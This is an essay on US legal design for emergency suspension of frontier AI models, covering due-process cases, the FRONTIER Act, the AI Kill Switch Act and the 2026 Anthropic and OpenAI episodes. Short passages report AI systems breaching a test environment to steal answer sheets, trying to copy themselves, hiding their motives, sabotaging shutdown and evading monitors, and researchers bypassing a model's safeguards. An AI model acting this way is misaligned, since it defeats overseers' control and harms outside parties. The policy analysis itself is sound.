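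A trial judge had blocked these orders as too subjective, after one company won appeals against three of them. The Supreme Court disagreed. The law defined imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it, and the Court thought this was specific enough to control inspectors. The three successful appeals showed that the review procedure worked, although the Court did not decide what it would do about a pattern of abuse.

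*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's license for 90 days if the driver was arrested for drunk driving and refused a breath test. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, five to four. It said that when prompt review is available afterward, the government generally needs only "a reasonably reliable basis" for acting first. The officer had to report the refusal under oath, another witness had to endorse the report, and the driver could get an immediate walk-in hearing at a local registry office.

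New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days because a test found a drug in his horse. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the test as grounds for suspending him before a hearing, but held that the lack of a prompt hearing afterward violated due process. The law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer would probably serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

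The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The statute gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. The Court unanimously found 90 days acceptable, mainly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. It added that a rushed decision could hurt the suspended officer, since an agency in doubt may leave the suspension in place.

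The government therefore needs a weighty interest, reliable grounds and a prompt hearing. Preventing a catastrophe is a weighty interest. Reliable grounds are harder to find for AI, because the officials in these cases relied on something that had already happened, such as a refused test or an indictment. A break-in leaves logs that experts can examine, so an order to disconnect weights during a theft would rest on similar evidence. An order to withdraw a model because officials think it has become too capable would rest on a prediction. A finding by an assessor or test team outside the regulator's control could give such an order some of the independent support that the grand jury's indictment gave the suspension in *Mallen*.

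### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model. It would be the only lawful way for federal officials to do so because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 works as follows:

- *Finding.* The Secretary must find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk and explain the facts and main reasons in writing. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them.
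- *Contents.* The order must name the developer and the model, describe what creates the risk, and list the restrictions and the time for compliance. It must also state what would end the order and any corrective action that would remove the risk.
- *Notice.* The Secretary may first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent. In that case, the chance to fix it must follow promptly.
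- *Hearing.* The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
- *Duration.* A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, or until 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.
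- *Rescission.* The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the danger is no longer imminent, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.
- *Publicity.* Four congressional committees receive each order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not provisional orders.
- *Penalties.* A violation costs up to $10 million a day. A willful violation can also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison.

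The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that leaves a model in service but forbids remote access to its weights until the developer removes a compromised supplier's account. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned or merged versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This prevents a developer from escaping the order by renaming its model.

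Section 8 has a serious gap in weight security. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. Suppose a developer has finished training a model, has not released it, and keeps the weights on a server that an intruder has broken into. The Secretary could argue that storing the weights is part of development. The developer could answer that the bill lists storage and development separately, so they must mean different things. Adding "storage" to the emergency power would settle the question.

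The provision on technical assessments also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish test methods, since the duty to apply them begins only after they are published. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods within a fixed period and update them every year.

### An order served on March 1, 2027

Suppose the bill is in force and the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice. If both sides use all the time they have, the order proceeds like this:

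| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The developer receives the order, which takes effect immediately |
| March 4 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary issues a final order |
| July 14 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

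A cautious Secretary would sign the final order on April 14. A final order is valid only if a provisional one is still in effect, and the bill does not specify whether a provisional order ends at the start or the end of its last day.

The developer could lose 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. At METR's rate, the time horizons of competing models would more than double in that period, so the model could lose much of its commercial value even if the order was a mistake and the Secretary later lifted it.

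The hearing decision could come on day 40 of a 45-day order, which is close to what the Court rejected in *Barchi*. The government could reasonably respond that its interest is stronger than a racing board's, that *Mallen* allowed 90 days, and that the developer can speed up the decision. A developer that requested a hearing on March 2 would get a decision by April 1, and the provisional order would lapse by April 8 at the latest. But the Secretary may pick the hearing officer, and also makes the final decision on the Secretary's own order. An administrative judge from another department would be a better check.

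The bill bars courts from reviewing the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception does not cover a claim that the Secretary misread the evidence, and it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order violated a developer's rights.

If the Secretary never issues a final order, the text seems to rule out ordinary review. A Secretary with a weak case could keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. By contrast, under the law in *Hodel*, a mine operator could request temporary relief immediately, was entitled to an answer within five days and could go to court if the answer was no. Congress could give AI developers the same rights and keep the order in force while the court considers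 the request.

### What counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the phrase without narrowing it. The word "present" is a problem because any catastrophic risk that exists today is arguably present, even if the disaster is years away. For example, if forty employees can copy a model's weights, there is a present risk that one of them will someday sell a copy to terrorists. An official could use that reading to suspend nearly any powerful model.

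The definition in *Hodel* is tighter because it compares two periods, the time until the harm and the time needed to correct the problem. It needs one change for AI, because a thief might copy the weights today and use them in an attack next year, long after the regulator could have changed the license. The last good chance to prevent that attack is today. An AI statute could call a danger imminent if the model may cause a catastrophe, or someone may make the catastrophe much harder to prevent, before the ordinary licensing procedures could deal with the danger.

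Requiring the Secretary to show that disaster was more likely than not would rule out acting on a 2 percent chance of a million deaths. The test in the mining law was whether a rational person would stay exposed to the danger while someone corrected it, which lets an official consider both probability and severity. Under such a test, an intruder inside the network would justify an emergency order, while forty employees with too much access, and no sign of an attack, would justify only reopening the license.

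A definition can also be so narrow or unclear that officials are afraid to use it. The EPA's inspector general found that the agency had enough information in June 2015 to issue an emergency order over the contaminated drinking water in Flint, Michigan. It did not issue one until January 2016, partly because its staff wrongly believed they lacked the authority. An AI statute should therefore include a few examples of qualifying dangers, such as a theft in progress.

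### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could then order a response proportionate to the incident, up to a complete shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

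Requiring an incident means the government must prove more than a prediction, but it can also mean that the government cannot act until people have died. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," which is broader than the power in the bill's text. The bill's list of incidents covers unauthorized access to model weights only if the AI system itself obtains it, so the Secretary could not act under this bill if a person stole them.

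The bill also excludes anything that happens in "structured testing," which could cause a dispute over the event that preceded the bill. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI's models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face to get answer sheets during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during a test, and the government could reply that the test legally ended when the models entered another company's systems. A drafter should exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

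The emergency procedure is faster than the one in section 8 but offers the company less protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can then go directly to the D.C. Circuit. But the order has no expiry date, so if the company loses, the bill never requires the Secretary to justify the order again.

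The bill's most useful idea is to make developers prepare for a suspension. They would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down, and the Secretary would have to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not mention that risk, although suddenly suspending a model could harm a hospital or power company that relied on it. Even a well-prepared developer might fail to stop a capable model. Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the off switch.

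### Proving the case, and to whom

Whether the Secretary can prove a case in 45 days depends on the type of danger. A forensic team could probably establish within two or three weeks how an intruder reached the weights. Showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may take longer, unless the government has already prepared the tests.

The standard of proof, "adequate evidence," is fairly low. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules also use it for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. This standard is sensible for the first few weeks, when waiting for certainty could be disastrous, but it is weak support for a suspension that the Secretary can keep renewing.

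The bill would make it hard to use intelligence reports at the hearing. It lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex, but it also requires the Secretary to give the developer everything the order is based on, with no exceptions. If a foreign informant reported an attempted theft, the Secretary would have to disclose the report to the developer or not rely on it. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances read such evidence on the developer's behalf.

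Once the provisional order lapses, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and a new provisional order needs "materially different" facts. New test results might qualify, but a court might instead consider them better evidence of the same facts. A dangerous model could therefore return to service because the tests took 50 days. The Secretary might also issue a final order before the evidence is ready, to avoid missing the deadline.

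Section 303 of the Clean Air Act offers a better approach. It lets the EPA ask a federal court to stop pollution that presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*). The EPA may issue its own order only if a lawsuit could not protect the public quickly enough. The order lasts at most 60 days unless the EPA sues within that period, which extends it by 14 days, or longer if the court agrees (FindLaw, *42 U.S.C. § 7603. Emergency powers*). EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) calls this a "gap-filling" power.

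An AI statute could copy the extension. A Secretary who needed more time would go to the federal district court in Washington before day 45, show what testing remained and ask for up to 30 more days. The maximum of 75 days would be shorter than the 90 days in *Mallen*, and a judge would see the evidence before the suspension was extended.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same district court would review final orders, but it could set one aside only if the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the danger was remote might still have to uphold the order. This deference is reasonable at first, because judges know little about AI and a mistaken release may be irreversible. It is harder to justify after six months, when the Secretary should have test results and the developer will have suffered most of the harm from the suspension. Congress could keep the lenient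 standard for the first final order and require the government to prove its case to the judge before a second renewal.

### Dangers that outlast the order

Some dangers last longer than 135 days. A model that can design a new pathogen will still be able to do so next year, and the bill sets no limit on renewals. Keeping such a model out of service for three years would take 11 renewals. Each needs a new finding, but if nothing has changed, the Secretary could reach the same conclusion from the same facts, and the emergency order would become a permanent ban without the procedure that normally comes before one.

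The federal hazardous waste law lets the EPA issue orders with no expiry date against an imminent danger. That makes sense for buried chemicals, which can remain dangerous for decades. An AI model's danger is more likely to change, because defenses improve and other developers release models with the same abilities. A limited number of renewals is therefore better than an indefinite order. In a licensing regime, the Secretary could be allowed to renew an order twice, giving about 10 months in all to amend or revoke the license through ordinary proceedings. The FRONTIER Act does not license developers, so it has no ordinary proceeding that could replace an emergency order.

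An emergency order may achieve little once the weights are public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model. Shutting down the developer's own service could even increase the risk by pushing users to downloaded copies, which may lack the service's safeguards and usage records. The developer could also argue that one ground for finding a catastrophic risk no longer applies, because it requires the model to give help with weapons that "is not publicly available," and anyone can get that help from a public copy.

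A theft is different because the thief may have the only copy of the model outside the developer's control. Suspending the developer's service would not affect that copy, but disconnecting the system where the developer stores the model could stop a second theft or interrupt an unfinished one. Congress should require the Secretary to explain in each order how the restriction would reduce the danger, given any copies the developer no longer controls.

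## Keeping the license from being used for other ends

An emergency order is at least a document that a developer can challenge, but officials can often get what they want without one. Suppose a developer has asked its regulator to approve twelve accounts with access to its model weights. An official could leave the request unanswered, hint that approval would come faster if the company's chatbot gave answers more favorable to the President, or offer approval in return for cheap computing for another agency. Under the APA, courts generally review only an agency's final actions, and none of these is a final action.

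### Pressure on broadcasters

Section 326 of the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programs, but its chairmen have influenced programs in other ways. In 1974, congressional committees told the FCC to act on sex and violence on television. Chairman Richard Wiley doubted that the FCC could lawfully regulate programs directly. He instead met network executives, urged them to act themselves and raised the possibility of FCC action if they did not. In 1975 the networks and their trade association agreed to keep programs unsuitable for families off the air in the early evening.

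Writers and producers sued. In *Writers Guild of America, West v. FCC* (1976), a federal trial judge in Los Angeles found that government threats had produced this "family viewing hour." He held that the FCC had violated the First Amendment and had made policy without the APA's procedures. But the Ninth Circuit vacated the decision in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. In 1983, after eight years of litigation, the FCC made the final ruling on its own conduct, concluding that Wiley had persuaded the networks without coercing them.

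More recent pressure has often come while a company needed something from the FCC. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of CBS. To win approval, Skydance promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had said the lawsuit was separate from the agency's review.

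That September, Carr objected to remarks by the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he told a podcast interviewer. Within hours Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival for $6.2 billion, dropped Kimmel's program from its ABC stations, and ABC suspended it for nearly a week. Carr denied threatening anyone's license.

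In January 2026, FCC staff warned talk shows not to assume they were exempt from the equal-time rule, under which a station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer it to the candidate's rivals. The next month, Stephen Colbert told his audience that CBS's lawyers had kept his interview with a Texas Senate candidate off the air. CBS replied that it had only advised him about the rule. The FCC never ordered CBS to drop the interview, so CBS had no order to appeal.

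The main legal limit on such pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA could sue, because officials may not coerce a private company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. Courts judge coercion by the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

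*Vullo* would help an AI developer whose regulator linked a security approval to its chatbot's political answers. It would do little for a developer whose regulator hinted that it should buy secure hardware from a friend's company, since that demand does not target speech. A developer would also need evidence of what the official said, and might win on the law but get no compensation. In 2025, after the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

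### The model releases of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the federal government dealt with frontier models through a formal order, requests and private negotiations. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

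The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. An agency that already had some other power over AI models could still use that power.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required an export license before any foreign person, including a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

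The government had a security reason. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse these abilities. Mayer Brown thought the public record provided a factual basis for this fear.

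Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order and found that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

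The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the military-intelligence power to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

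The department relaxed the controls on June 26 for certain trusted partners using Mythos 5, and lifted them entirely on June 30. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behavior Amazon had reported. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. An Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the June 12 letter, but once the controls were gone, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

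Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's own tests gave some support for caution. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some components of an attack in two web browsers, though it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview on June 26, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

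After more government testing and meetings, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to the public two days later. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a "green light," but a White House official disputed the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called a "collaborative back and forth." The public therefore cannot tell which changes the government wanted, or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

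The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and the coverage threshold were classified, although the framework itself was not. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials told companies that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art." In September, a source summarized the definition as "you know what I mean" in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) article.

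### Safety measure or favoritism?

Critics from opposite sides of American politics reached similar conclusions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic order worked as a threat to every other developer, making later requests voluntary in name only. It warns that an administration with secret criteria could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival backed by the President's family go ahead. These examples are hypothetical, and the center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

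The libertarian Cato Institute opposes pre-approval of AI models, but considers the informal system worse in some ways than a formal one. It argues that a licensing statute would at least require officials to publish reasons and allow companies to appeal. Nobody outside the informal talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough.

Some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports this speculation and notes that the Commerce Department could have ended it by publishing the threat and the steps that would remove it.

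The government's motive is unclear from the public evidence. Amazon's report was real, and the controls ended soon after Anthropic dealt with it. The government also restrained OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. But Anthropic received a binding order that took effect within hours, while OpenAI received a request before launch. The difference could reflect retaliation, or only that Anthropic's models were already on the market. Under *Melody Music*, the case about rigged quiz shows, a licensing agency would have had to explain that difference in writing.

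### Connection and proportion in land-use permits

The Supreme Court has limited officials' power to trade building permits for unrelated benefits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beachfront bungalow with a larger house. The commission would agree only if they let the public walk across their beach, because the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court ruled for the family because letting people already on the beach cross the lot would not restore the view from the road. It held that a condition must have an "essential nexus," or connection, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

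*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. A store owner in Oregon wanted to nearly double the size of the store. The city demanded part of the land for a public greenway beside a creek and a strip for a bicycle path. Both had some connection to the flooding and traffic that a bigger store might cause. But the Court required the city to make a finding, specific to the project, that the demand was in "rough proportionality" to the project's effects. The city had found only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic, without showing that it would.

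The Court later applied these tests to permit denials and demands for money. Coy Koontz wanted to build on part of his wetland in Florida and offered to preserve the rest. A water district demanded that he shrink the project or pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and it denied the permit when he declined. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that both tests applied even though the district had taken nothing from him. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a case about a $23,420 traffic fee for building one small house, it unanimously held that permit conditions set by legislatures are not exempt. It did not decide how closely a fee on a whole class of projects must fit each one.

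These tests probably do not bind an AI regulator directly. They come from the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without compensation, and they apply to demands that would be a taking if the government imposed them outright. An order to reduce the number of employees who can copy model weights, for example, does not take the weights.

A demand that the developer hand over its weights or trade secrets would be closer to a taking. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require pesticide makers to submit secret data in exchange for permission to sell their products, because the makers knew the government might later disclose it. In *Nollan*, the Court distinguished that case because building on one's own land is a right, not a government benefit. A license to operate a dangerous model looks more like a pesticide registration, but the comparison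 is weaker since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit.

Congress can avoid the constitutional question by writing both tests into the statute:

1. *Connection.* The regulator may not seek anything from an applicant or holder, including money, services or changes to a model's answers, unless it would reduce a risk that the Act covers and that the company's own models create.
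2. *Proportion.* The regulator shall find in writing that the burden is roughly proportional to that risk.
3. *Refusal and delay.* Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply whether the regulator grants, refuses or postpones a decision.
4. *Offers.* The regulator may not give weight to an offer of something that it could not lawfully demand.
5. *Commitments.* A company's promise has no effect on its license unless the regulator adopts it as a license condition and publishes the reasons.

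A demand to remove permission to copy weights from twenty-eight of forty accounts would pass if the regulator had evidence that those accounts didn't need it. A demand for protected chips in every data center, including those that never hold weights, would have some connection to theft but be out of proportion. A demand for discounted access for federal agencies would fail the first test because it has no connection to theft.

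Paragraph 5 addresses arrangements like the one that ended the Anthropic controls. It is sensible to require a developer of models that can hack to report malicious activity, but rivals and the public should be able to see that requirement, and the regulator should have to explain why it applies to only one company.

The clause could discourage negotiation. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Koontz*, warned that officials who feared lawsuits over every suggestion would simply refuse permits. The majority answered that an official may propose several options if at least one satisfies both tests. An AI statute should adopt that rule so that regulators and developers can keep negotiating.

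### When a license controls speech

A developer would have stronger protection if releasing a model counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the licensing system lacked three safeguards. It held that a censor must go to court to ban a film, must bear the burden of proof there, and may delay the film only briefly before a prompt judicial decision.

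*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned vague permit criteria. An Ohio city let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable." The Court struck this down without waiting for the mayor to abuse the power. It reasoned that a newspaper needing a new permit every year might soften its coverage of the mayor, and nobody could prove it had. The newspaper could therefore sue before applying for a permit. A similar right would let AI developers challenge vague licensing criteria before the regulator has a grievance against them, when they would be less afraid to sue.

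The Court was more lenient in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, and advocates of legal marijuana complained that the system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The Court unanimously held that the safeguards were not required, because the permit rules were not based on what the speakers intended to say. But such a system still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and to let courts review their decisions. Chicago's rules listed the grounds for refusal and required officials to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal.

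Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online despite export controls, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, since nobody can read ideas from billions of numbers. A developer could instead argue that the model's answers are speech because the developer's engineers shape them through training. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if courts do protect models as speech, they may allow regulation of what a program does, as the Second Circuit did for software that unlocked DVDs in *Universal City Studios v.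 Corley* (2001).

Mark and Scher treat the First Amendment as one of three main sources of legal challenges to restrictions on AI development and release. They conclude that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers plan for those challenges. For a drafter, planning for them means treating *Thomas* as the minimum. The weight-security condition should meet it easily, because it limits who can copy the weights regardless of the content of the model's answers.

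A ban on releasing a model because it gives dangerous information is more vulnerable to legal challenge, since a court might see it as a restriction on content and apply *Freedman*. That would be a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because its provisional emergency orders can last 45 days with almost no access to a court, and the developer, not the government, must start the lawsuit. The quick hearing for temporary relief and the court order for any extension, both suggested earlier, would make the procedure easier to defend.

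### The gap in the exclusive-means clause

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives tries to stop officials from restricting developers informally. It requires any federal official, "including the President," to use the emergency procedure for any action whose purpose or effect is to suspend, restrict, condition or otherwise limit a developer's work on a frontier model. No other law may authorize such an action unless it expressly refers to the emergency provision. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue.

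But the clause covers an action only if it is based wholly or substantially on an "imminent catastrophic risk." The June 12 letter relied on the danger that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The government could issue the same letter after the bill passed and argue that the clause did not apply. An official could also avoid the clause by describing a risk as serious but not imminent, which would give officials more freedom when their evidence of danger was weaker.

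The clause might also do little about a request like the one to OpenAI. The words "any action" and "purpose or effect" may be broad enough to cover a request, but declaring the request unenforceable achieves nothing once the company has complied. Only the developer can sue under the clause, so a customer who lost access to a model could not.

A better clause would depend on the effect of the government's action. The Center for American Progress recommends disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used." Congress could keep export controls but require any order that in practice withdraws a model from most American users to meet the emergency procedure's requirements for written findings, expiry and review. The June 12 letter would have triggered these requirements, but a ban on sales to a foreign army would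 not. The court and lawyers with security clearances could see any classified evidence.

### Deadlines, contact logs and published reasons

An official who can delay a decision indefinitely can misuse that power without making a threat. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for decisions about emergency orders but none for decisions about licensing independent verification organizations, so an official could keep out a demanding assessor by leaving its application unanswered. The APA lets courts compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but courts usually give agencies considerable time.

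A licensing deadline needs a consequence if the regulator misses it. California law can treat a building project as approved when local officials take too long, but automatic approval would be dangerous for an AI model with weak security. Automatic refusal would reward officials for stalling. Congress could instead require that a weight-security application go to an administrative judge if the regulator misses its deadline. The judge would have 30 days to apply the published standard. The developer would still have to prove that its weights were safe, and an official who stalled would lose control of the decision.

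Contact logs can preserve evidence of pressure. In many proceedings, FCC rules require anyone who makes a private presentation to the agency's decision-makers to file a summary, generally within two business days. These summaries mainly cover what companies tell the agency. An AI licensing log should also cover what officials ask of companies. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that the APA's ban on private contacts in formal, trial-type proceedings applies to the President and White House staff. But most AI licensing decisions would use simpler written procedures that the ban does not cover.

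The statute should therefore require officials, including White House staff, to record every conversation with a developer about a pending decision or the timing of a release. The regulator would publish each record within five business days, with security details removed, and give an inspector general the full version. If someone later proved that an official had hidden a contact, the regulator would have to show that the contact had not affected the decision. These records would have shown which changes to GPT-5.6 the government requested and which OpenAI chose to make. They would not have stopped Carr from speaking on a podcast, and determined officials could still find ways to talk in private.

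Published reasons are useful only if the standard behind them is public too. The government has good grounds for keeping individual test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn which methods work. Those grounds do not apply to the procedure, the types of ability it tests, or the level of performance that makes a model "covered." Developers planning a release need that information, and so do small companies that were absent when officials explained the August framework.

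### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress's standard way to keep a president from directing licensing decisions used to be to give the power to a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on June 29, 2026 the Court overruled that case, six to three, and held that the commissioners' protection is unconstitutional. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the reasoning applies to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, which would almost certainly include an AI licensing commission.

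The Court recognized some exceptions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts cited the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily carry executive power. An AI regulator that grants licenses and fines companies would have trouble arguing that it resembles the Federal Reserve.

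A commission might still be worth having because a member who disagrees can publish a dissent, though the President could now dismiss that member for doing so. The FRONTIER Act would not make the regulator independent. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules, and would personally control the emergency power. The same office issued the June 12 letter to Anthropic.

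Congress therefore has to rely on limits that bind whoever holds the office, such as fixed criteria, deadlines and written findings. It may also be able to protect the career engineers who run the security tests from being fired over unwelcome results, since *Slaughter* concerned agency heads, though that protection could also be challenged. Judges are the most dependably independent because the President cannot remove them. If a regulator must persuade a judge before keeping a model off the market for more than a few weeks, a president who replaces the regulator still has to produce the evidence.
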